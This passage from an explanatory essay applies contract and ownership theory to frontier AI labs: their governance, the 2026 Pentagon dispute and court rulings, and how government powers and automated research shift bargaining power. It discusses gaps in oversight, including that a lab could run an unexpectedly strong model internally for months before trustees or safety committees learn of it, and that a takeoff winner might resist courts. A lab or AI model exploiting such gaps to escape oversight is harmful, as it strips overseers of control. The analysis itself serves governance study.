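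Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. They identify only one other company with such guardians, Anthropic, besides the two that failed, so these cases do not establish how often guardians fail. OpenAI is also a disputed example. Fried and Reiter believe the board acted partly for safety reasons, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the board's actions to a breakdown in trust.

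The two cases also fit a different explanation, which is that somebody else could get around the guardians' decision using assets the guardians did not control. Ben & Jerry's directors could decide about the mission, but Unilever could still give the licensee what it needed to go on selling. OpenAI's directors controlled the models' owner, but Microsoft had its own licence and could offer the staff jobs. This explanation supports giving guardians more control over the assets, whereas Fried and Reiter's argument supports giving them less.

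The case for guardians is that a company can harm people outside it, and neither profits nor the theory's joint surplus includes that harm. Delaware's public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, may sacrifice some profit for a public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* argues that this is not enough, because the legal form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it or give them any incentive to consider it. If shareholders elect the whole board, directors who put the public ahead of profit too often can expect to lose their seats.

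A kill switch addresses only part of this problem. Suppose holding back a model would cost shareholders $10 billion. Doing so makes sense if it would spare outsiders $15 billion in harm, but not if it would spare them only $1 billion. Shareholders who care only about their returns lose $10 billion either way, so they have the same reason to remove the guardians whether or not the guardians are right to hold the model back.

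People with a small stake may do better. Suppose someone gives a dollar of harm to outsiders a tenth of the weight of a dollar of her own. If she owned the whole company, she would lose $10 billion by holding the model back, so she would release it even in the first case, where she counts the harm as $1.5 billion. If she owned a tenth of the company, she would lose only $1 billion, so she would hold the model back in the first case and release it in the second, where she counts the harm as $0.1 billion. With no stake, she would hold it back in both cases unless she also counted the good it could do.

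By this reasoning, Anthropic's founders, who own about a tenth of the company, might be better guardians than either ordinary investors or trustees with nothing at stake. That depends on whether they estimate the harm honestly. They may well underestimate it, because they have spent years building the models and want Anthropic to beat its competitors for reasons besides money. Outside trustees are a check on that mistake. But the founders helped pick the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

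The share sale also seems to have changed whom the kill switch protects. Fried and Reiter, who wrote before Anthropic published its new share classes, expected the switch to reassure investors by letting them remove guardians who went too far. If the founders and employees now control it, investors can no longer count on it to protect their money, and both they and the trust depend on whether the founders choose to use it.

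### A strong model that no policy covers

Suppose a lab's training run produces a model far stronger than anyone there expected. Nobody outside the lab has access to it, and no policy, contract or law settles what to do next. The public documents suggest the following answers, though the companies' internal rules may add to them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it first | Researchers, then executives | Researchers, then executives |
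| Who may order it run | The chief executive, unless the board objects | The chief executive, unless the board objects |
| Who may order it paused | The chief executive or a board majority | The chief executive, a board majority, and perhaps the Foundation's safety committee |
| Who may share it | The chief executive or the board, possibly after notice to the trust | The chief executive or the board, but the safety committee can halt a release |
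| Who can replace the directors | The trust (four) and the founders (three) | The Foundation (all of them) |

At both labs the board has formal authority over all these decisions, but the chief executive would probably make the first decisions. Frazier saw nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that expressly requires management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model, and a decision to keep running one internally attracts even less attention. An executive who was unsure whether the board had to approve could carry on until a director asked.

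Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee is the obvious place to take such news, but it relies on someone to report it. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic had to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model. It could train such a model and use it for its own research for months without triggering this requirement. If the new charter keeps the same rule, the trust might hear about the model only when Anthropic wanted to share it.

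OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger position, but its power over models used internally is uncertain. Stokel-Walker describes a power to change safety procedures, up to halting a release. Under that power, the committee might be able to require tighter security around a model used only inside the company, but not to shut it down, because the model has not been released. Fried and Reiter describe a broader power to block any company "actions relating to safety and security," which would let the committee stop internal use too. Executives who wanted to continue could argue that using a model for research is a commercial decision, and the committee would have to show that it was also a matter of safety.

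Before sharing the model, OpenAI would have to consider whether Microsoft's licence covered it, and Anthropic would have to check its contracts with partners. Sharing also gives the guardians their clearest opportunity to act, because a transfer or release is visible. Both structures therefore provide more oversight when a model leaves the company than while the company uses it internally. That made sense when most of the danger came from customers, but it leaves too little oversight of internal use when a lab can use the model to do AI research.

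To close this gap, the trust and the Foundation need to know sooner. More votes would not help, since they can already replace a majority of directors. A lab could be required to tell the trustees or the safety committee whenever a model beat the lab's own forecast by a set margin on agreed tests, before anyone used the model for further research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators. They could do the same job if they were allowed to report directly to the trustees. However, the lab would still write the forecasts, and it could avoid having to tell anyone by forecasting very strong models every time.

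## When can a government override the owner?

The founders, trustees, landlords and licensees who control a lab's assets decide only what the law leaves open, and the law can change. No federal statute currently limits how quickly a lab may train stronger models, so the lab decides. If Congress set a limit, the lab would lose that decision even if its investors had already paid for the chips. The government usually owes owners no compensation for restricting their rights like this, unless it takes the property itself or leaves it nearly worthless.

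An owner who expects this may invest less, just as a supplier does when it expects hold-up. Suppose a training run costs 40 and has a 50% chance of producing a model worth 100. The run's expected value is 50, so the lab goes ahead. If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will take a successful model and pay only 50 for it, the expected value falls to 37.5, less than the cost, and the lab cancels the run.

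### What each power can reach

States have some powers of their own, such as the attorneys general's supervision of OpenAI's foundation. The federal government has six main ones.

| Power | Weights | Compute | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement (refusing to buy, or insisting on terms) | Only through terms the lab accepts | Indirectly, if suppliers fear losing government business | No |
| Supply-chain designation | Can keep a model out of government systems, but can't take it | Not directly | No |
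| Export controls | Can restrict transfers and foreign access | Can restrict chip exports | Can restrict what foreign staff may see |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, as a service the lab must supply | Yes | No |
| Emergency powers | Can block dealings that involve foreign interests | The same, with wider powers in wartime | Can block dealings with foreigners, but can't make anyone work |
| Taking with compensation | Yes, if a statute allows it | Yes, if a statute allows it | No |

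The Defense Production Act probably gives the US government its strongest peacetime power over compute. It lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. For example, he could order a cloud company to give the military first use of a data center that a lab had rented. The act also shields companies that comply from damages, so the lab might have no claim against the cloud company. It is less clear whether the act could make a lab retrain a model, or supply one on terms it had rejected, because the lab could argue that it does not make the product being ordered. The power to put defense orders first does not cover employment contracts.

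The main law on economic emergencies requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. It lets the President block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop a lab from licensing its weights to a foreign company, but not to get a copy for the government. An older law lets him take control of communications facilities, and pay their owners, during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers could argue about whether those facilities include data centers.

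The Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown* is a precedent against a president seizing a lab without a statute authorizing it. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him the authority to do so.

If Congress authorizes a taking, the owner can't refuse, but the Constitution requires just compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so a lab whose weights were trade secrets would have a claim. The amount would be hard for a court to set, because the government could take a copy and leave the original. The lab might lose little if the copy stayed secret, but most of its value if the government gave the copy to competitors. Buying out a whole company would be extremely expensive.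 Anthropic, for example, was worth roughly $1.4 trillion in November 2026, judging by the founders' shares.

Even if it paid compensation, the government could not force a lab's staff to work for it, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor except as criminal punishment. Congress could in principle draft people into national service, but a drafted researcher could still withhold her best ideas. A government that seized a lab would therefore have the same problem as the lenders in Hart and Moore's debt model, who can seize the assets but can't make the founder keep working.

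### Two forbidden uses

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved several of these powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how it began. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

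The Pentagon would have had most of the residual control under either side's terms. The dispute was over two uses that both sides had foreseen. Anthropic wanted to ban those and allow the rest, so the Pentagon would have decided about nearly any unforeseen use. But Anthropic's terms left room for argument about where autonomous warfare begins and who could grant exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception.

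Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It could enforce the two bans only by going to court or by declining to supply the next version.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the company's restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. Anthropic refused. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission-centered structure gave it less room to accept such a contract than OpenAI had.

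On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and Anthropic ran its models on their chips. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government could thus have used its control over its own purchasing to cut off much of Anthropic's compute, even though it had no claim to the chips.

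### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

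In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order other companies to boycott it. But the government remains free to choose another AI supplier. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that a president clearly lacks authority to tell agencies to stop using a product.

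The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result on September 25 under a broader 2018 law, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch, but they noted that the company shapes every new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber."

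That reasoning treats control over future models as a source of power over the customer, much as property rights theory would. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argued on the government's side that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable worry for a buyer, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another supplier. The designation also restricted what the Pentagon's contractors could use. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

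Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The second designation remains in force and has influence beyond its legal scope. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

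The litigation has not ended. The government's appeal of Lin's March order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and although AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists the California case as terminated, that refers only to the trial court. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), dated November 20, said the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since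 2018.

### Eighteen days in June

Export controls interrupted Anthropic's business much faster. On June 12, 2026, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national" to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which it had launched three days earlier. AllMind, which relies on Anthropic's statements, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans. The government lifted the controls on June 30, but Mythos 5 returned only for certain US organizations. Anthropic disputed the basis for the directive.

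Anthropic kept its weights, chips and staff throughout those 18 days, but it effectively lost the right to sell its newest models. The phrase "any foreign national" is broad enough to include Anthropic's own foreign researchers. It does not include American staff, so the directive, as quoted, would have let Anthropic keep using the models for its own research. Like the trust and foundation arrangements, this control restricted outsiders' use of a model more than the lab's own use.

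The episode may help to explain why labs cooperate with rules that are formally voluntary, since a lab that knows the government can stop its sales overnight has good reason to treat requests as mandatory. An executive order in early June had asked labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In late September the White House added a second order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Yet by October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system.

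The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it when Conner wrote, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A lab that has seen the framework may know more, but if the text leaves a case open, the officials who can threaten export controls will probably decide it. This gives the government something like residual control over releases, even though it does not own the labs and no statute clearly grants it that control.

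### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could put such powers into law. As of December 4, 2026, there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

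The MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab could release an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors describe it as formalizing what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations to check models. An earlier version of FRONTIER, introduced in July with three sponsors from each party, would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to Policy Gradients.

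The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The act would therefore cover powerful unreleased models that a lab's trustees might not hear about. The regulator could also limit how fast a lab's capabilities grew or how much it put into developing new models. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

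These proposals leave many decisions to officials because Congress can't describe future models any better than a contract can. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu argued in 2003 that law is incomplete too, so someone must have the power to interpret and extend it when new cases arise. A regulator can act before damage occurs, while courts usually wait for somebody to sue, so Pistor and Xu favor giving that power to a regulator when the potential harm is large and officials can identify in advance the kinds of conduct that cause it. The first condition seems to hold for frontier AI, but it is less certain that officials could tell which training runs were dangerous.

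Labs are trying to influence these limits. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

### Would public ownership be safer?

A government could also own the lab. The 1997 paper on prisons by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny offers a general model of the choice between public and private ownership. In the model, the manager of a service can cut costs in ways that lower quality or find ways to improve it, and no contract can specify either.

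A private owner may cut costs without asking anyone, so he keeps all the savings and ignores the lost quality. He has to negotiate with the government to be paid for improvements, and gets half their value. A public manager needs permission for both. The government can also replace him and still use part of his idea, so his incentives are weaker:

public manager's marginal return = ½ × (share of the idea's value lost without him) × (net gain from the idea).

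In this invented example, each unit of cost-cutting saves 10 and lowers quality by 3, and each unit of improvement is worth 8. One more unit of either takes as much effort as the number of units already done. If the government replaced the public manager, it would lose half the value of his ideas, so he keeps a quarter of any net gain. In the last row, each unit of cost-cutting also does 5 of damage to outsiders, which the government takes into account.

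| | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | 10 units | 1.75 units |
| Improvement | 4 units | 2 units |
| Surplus | 44 | About 24.7 |
| Surplus if cost-cutting harms outsiders | −6 | About 14.9 |

If harm to outsiders is ignored, private ownership is better, because the private owner does more of everything, including cost-cutting, and the lost quality is small. Once that harm is counted, the private owner cuts costs far too much, and public ownership is better. At an AI lab, cost-cutting might mean shorter safety tests or weaker protection against theft of the weights. Most of the people endangered by these savings would have no contract with the lab, so harm to third parties strengthens the case for public control.

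A government can also control a lab without owning it. If the private owner had to pay outsiders for the damage, he would cut costs by only 5 units and the surplus would be 21.5, which is higher than under the public manager. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule follows this logic. Liability works only if victims can prove who harmed them and the lab can pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the owner expected to pay only a fifth of the damage, the surplus would fall to 1.5. Because liability is least reliable for the largest harms, advance testing and the power to halt a model matter most for those harms.

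If each improvement in the model were worth 16 instead of 8, private ownership would again be better, at 66 against about 56.9 for public ownership, even with the harm to outsiders. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny favor private ownership where innovation matters a great deal, and few industries depend on it more than AI. A public lab could therefore miss valuable innovations, including some that make models safer. But people who think capabilities are already advancing too quickly may see a public lab's slower pace as an advantage.

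A larger difficulty is the theoretical model's assumption that the government cares about quality. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted to keep two safeguards and the government wanted to remove them. Anthropic may have been wrong about what its models could safely do, or about who should decide, but the case shows that a public owner may want fewer limits than a private one. A government that owned the most capable AI models would also command the army and the police, and it would no longer need the consent of a supplier that could refuse.

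Courts would then have to provide much of the remaining restraint, and they often defer to the government on military matters. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. Lin's ruling shows that courts can also stop a government from punishing a lab. But the company in that case had its own lawyers, money and reasons to sue, and a lab owned by the government would not.

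## What would a fast takeoff do to each party's bargaining power?

Anthropic waited six months for Judge Lin's main ruling on the Pentagon's measures and almost seven for the D.C. Circuit's. It released new models and rented more chips in the meantime, so the wait alone did not settle the dispute. In a fast takeoff, the same wait might have settled it, because one party to a contract could stop needing the others within six months. Bargaining power would then shift before anyone could enforce the old terms.

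### Three parties, before and after automation

This example uses invented numbers. A lab holds the weights, a cloud company holds the compute, and the lab's researchers bargain as a single group. The table shows what each combination of parties can earn. Each party's Shapley value, shown below that, is the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join.

| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, if the cloud company has a copy of the weights |
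|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lab and cloud company | 20 | 940 | 940 |
| Cloud company and staff | 40 | 100 | 950 |
| Lab and staff | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Cloud company alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Lab or staff alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lab's share** | 25 | about 463 | 30 |
| **Cloud company's share** | 40 | about 493 | 935 |
| **Staff's share** | 35 | about 43 | 35 |

Before automation, the three parties make 100 together. If the staff left, the lab and the cloud company would make only 20. Without the lab's weights, the staff could train another model on the cloud company's chips, and the two would make 40. Without those chips, the lab and its staff would make only 10 on whatever computing power they could find elsewhere. The chips are the hardest to do without, so the cloud company gets the most and the lab gets the least.

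Then models start doing most of the research. The three parties now earn 1,000 together, but the other two could earn 940 without the staff. The staff get 43, slightly more than before, but their share of the total falls from 35 percent to about 4 percent, so rising pay is poor evidence of bargaining power. A walkout would now reduce earnings by 6 percent instead of 80 percent, so a threat like the one OpenAI's staff made in November 2023 would probably fail.

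The lab's share jumps from 25 to 463 because the weights now do work that the staff used to do. The lab needs the cloud company's chips to earn much, and the cloud company needs the lab's weights, so they divide most of the gain about equally. The cloud company gets a little more because it could still make 100 with only the staff, while the lab could make only 40 with them.

In the last column, the cloud company has a licensed copy of the weights and may run it for research. It can make 900 on its own, so the lab has little left to offer, and the lab's share drops to 30, barely more than it got when the whole project was worth a tenth as much. The lab still has its weights, but it can no longer withhold them from the cloud company, the only party with enough chips.

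This conclusion does not depend much on the Shapley value. Under the rival rule from 1998, by which a party's alternative matters only if it is worth more than staying, the cloud company would still insist on at least 900. For the staff, the Shapley value has a separate justification: Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel found that wages settle at that value in firms whose skilled workers are hard to replace and free to leave. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans 2025) uses the Shapley value for such firms for this reason.

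The scarcity of compute matters more. If a second cloud company had the same chips to spare and neither company had a copy of the weights, the lab would get about 613 after automation, and each cloud company about 167. But every lab would want more chips during a takeoff, so spare capacity might be hard to find.

A copy also loses value as the lab's own model improves. If the old copy would now earn the cloud company only 300 alone and 350 with the staff, the lab's share recovers to 330 and the cloud company's falls to 635. But the lab needs chips to train a model that much better, and the cloud company could use those chips to improve its copy instead.

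### Research skill that a lab can own

A researcher who resigns takes with her a sense of which experiments are worth running. But if a model has learned some of it from her code, notes and corrections, the lab keeps that part in an asset it owns.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses Hart and Moore's theory to work out how this affects ownership. One example is a chain of cafes in which each manager knows what her neighborhood likes to eat. That knowledge and the cafe's ovens are useless without each other. As long as the knowledge exists only in the manager's head, headquarters gains no bargaining power by owning the ovens, because it can't use them without her. But if headquarters owned the ovens, she couldn't run the cafe alone, so she should own them. Slides by Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) reach the same answer in a simpler version with one manager.

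If software can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own the knowledge and the ovens together. In the model, central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafes, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realize without headquarters. If she could realize a fifth of that value, coordination has to raise the effort's value by more than 60 percent. Central ownership may be better even below this threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

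Headquarters must also be able to process all the knowledge it has recorded. With ten cafes and α still at a fifth, the threshold for λ is about 2.5 if headquarters can process what five of the managers know, and about 1.24 if it can process what all ten know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to help record more knowledge and process more of it at once.

Research teams at a lab fit this description fairly well. A researcher can do little without the lab's chips and code, so α is low. The teams compete for the same chips and contribute to the same model, so coordination is valuable. By this reasoning, automated research would favor central control by whoever controls the weights and chips.

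Retailers went through a small version of this in the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to set when each store should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said its co-founder Debbi Fields.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons local control might survive. Models do worse in rare situations with little data, and people on the spot can have an advantage in turbulent times. A takeoff would be unprecedented and turbulent, so a few researchers might matter a great deal even after models did most of the work. In that case, the staff's 43 may be too low.

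Staff who expect automation also have less reason to share what they know. Suppose that writing down a method adds 10 to joint earnings and 8 to what the lab could earn without the researcher, but nothing to what she could earn elsewhere. Under the earlier incentive formula, she gains half the difference between 10 and 8, which is 1. If she used the method herself and kept it in her head, she would gain half of the full 10, which is 5. The lab may get some of her knowledge anyway, because she reveals part of it every time she corrects a model's work.

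Shares would become more important to employees. Gans's model explains why founders usually sell their companies to outsiders. Insiders can collect part of a firm's value through their pay even if they don't own it, while outsiders benefit only as owners and so will pay more for it. Automation removes much of what insiders collect through pay. In the example, a tenth of the lab's 463 is 46, which is more than the staff get in total by bargaining. But shares without votes would give employees income and no say over the models.

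### How far automation had gone by late 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models.

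Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used an earlier milestone, which makes the same comparison for software engineers.

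These milestones come close to measuring bargaining power, since they compare what a company could do without its people with what it could do without its AI. In the table, those two figures are 20 and 40 before automation, and 940 and 100 afterwards. But passing the milestone would not by itself make the staff weak. They lose most of their power only when the others can do nearly everything without them. If the lab and the cloud company could make 500 without the staff, and the cloud company and the staff could make 490 without the weights, the staff would still get 255 of the 1,000.

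OpenAI's data show a sharper acceleration but give less evidence about its cause. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

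Automated research would explain this, but so would a backlog of unused research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it already had. If so, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up. The Anthropic study is better evidence of automation because METR looked for the cause, though much of the study concerns tasks with clear answers.

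Late 2026 therefore lies somewhere between the first two columns of the table. Models were speeding up research considerably, but the staff still mattered.

### Ninety days at ten times the speed

A fast takeoff would leave little time for the costless renegotiation that Grossman and Hart assume. If research moved twice as fast, the 90 days' notice in the Colossus agreements would cover what used to be six months of progress. If it moved ten times as fast, the notice period would cover about two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the seven months that the D.C. Circuit needed would cover almost six years.

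AI could help the lawyers work faster too. But the value of what the parties were dividing would change between meetings, and their directors and lenders would still need time to understand what they were approving.

Some powers can be used much faster than others. A cloud company can switch off machines in minutes, and the US government stopped sales of Anthropic's newest models overnight. A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, as Lin did in March, but a claim for damages usually takes far longer. The faster research goes, the more it helps to be able to act first and argue afterwards, which favors whoever physically has the asset. The older property rights tradition, which focused more on effective control than on legal title, may describe a takeoff better than Hart's.

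Delay also hurts some parties more than others. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its competitors and its cloud company threatens to cut it off. The lab could win in court a year later and still have lost its lead. A cloud company with its own copy of the weights could continue the research in the meantime. The lab would probably accept much worse terms to keep its chips running, even if it was sure it was in the right.

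### Promises to pay and threats to sue

When a lab asks for every chip a cloud company has, the lab probably can't pay their full value in advance, so it has to promise a share of what the research will earn. The cloud company then has to consider whether the lab will still pay once it has what it wanted.

In the second column of the table, the cloud company's alternative is to work with the staff for at most 100, so it should accept the lab's promise of 493 if it sees more than about a 20 percent chance of being paid. If it had a copy of the weights, it could make 900 alone. The lab would then have to offer 935, and the cloud company would have to be about 96 percent sure of being paid. A small doubt about payment could therefore block a deal that would raise total earnings from 900 to 1,000. The theory leaves this out by assuming that the parties always reach an efficient agreement.

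Shares make such a promise more believable, because the holder already owns part of the company and doesn't have to wait for a payment. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it some of this protection. But directors decide when to pay dividends, and a company could put them off for years while it spent everything on more research. If the winner of a takeoff became powerful enough to resist courts and governments, neither shares nor contracts would offer much protection.

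Damages are supposed to make breaking a contract unprofitable. Suppose the cloud company has a copy of the weights but has agreed not to use it for research. If it keeps the agreement, it gets 493. If it breaks it, it makes 900 but owes the lab the 463 that the lab would have received, which leaves it with 437. Full and certain damages would therefore deter the company from breaking the agreement.

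But the margin is small. The cloud company gains about 407 by breaking the contract, so damages of 463 deter it only if the lab has at least an 88 percent chance of collecting them. Commercial technology contracts often cap damages at a fixed amount, and with a cap of 100, the cloud company would keep 800. American courts also require reasonable proof of lost profits, and a lab would find it hard to prove what it would have earned from something nobody had ever built.

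A court order to stop using the weights would help more than damages, if it came in time and the court could tell whether the cloud company had obeyed. Otherwise the company might prefer to finish the research and pay damages afterwards.

### Bargaining over a secret model

In Hart and Moore's theory, the parties know what their assets are worth when they bargain. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI each hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. A partner that doesn't know about such a model can't ask for a share of what the lab earns from it.

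Suppose the cloud company thinks the lab's model cannot do research. It bargains as if nothing had been automated and accepts rent of 40, in a lease that permits any lawful use. The staff know the model can do research, and they get 43. The lab keeps 917, which is 454 more than the 463 it would keep if the cloud company also knew.

A cloud company will charge more if it suspects that the lab secretly has such a model. If it sees a 10 percent chance of this, it might ask for about 85, the weighted average of 40 and 493. A lab with no such model would then have 15 left to share with its staff, instead of 60. It would want to prove that it had no such model, which is hard to do without letting outsiders search its systems.

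A party with private information about a case the contract doesn't cover may also avoid asking for a clause, because asking would reveal the information. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists this among the standard explanations of incomplete contracts. A lab that suddenly wanted detailed terms on automated research would signal to its compute provider that it expected such research to matter soon, giving the provider a reason to raise its prices.

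Even evaluators with access to a lab can tell the public only part of what they find. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That is a sensible commercial reason, but the redactions also keep the evidence from suppliers and partners.

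Labs have started to disclose a little more. OpenAI's published loss data include an internal model, so its partners now know roughly how well that model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's own curve (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A cloud company can't learn from a loss curve what its tenant is doing with the model, but a lab that publishes one will find it harder to pretend that nothing has changed.

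### Promises that depend on a future together

Companies keep many promises that no court could enforce, because they want to go on doing business with each other. Economists call these arrangements relational contracts. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analyzed them in 2002 in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. In a simple version of their condition, a party keeps its promise if

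one-time gain from breaking it ≤ (yearly value of the relationship − yearly value of the best alternative) ÷ r,

where r is the yearly discount rate. If a partnership is worth $2 billion a year more than the alternative and r is 10 percent, a partner will resist any temptation below $20 billion.

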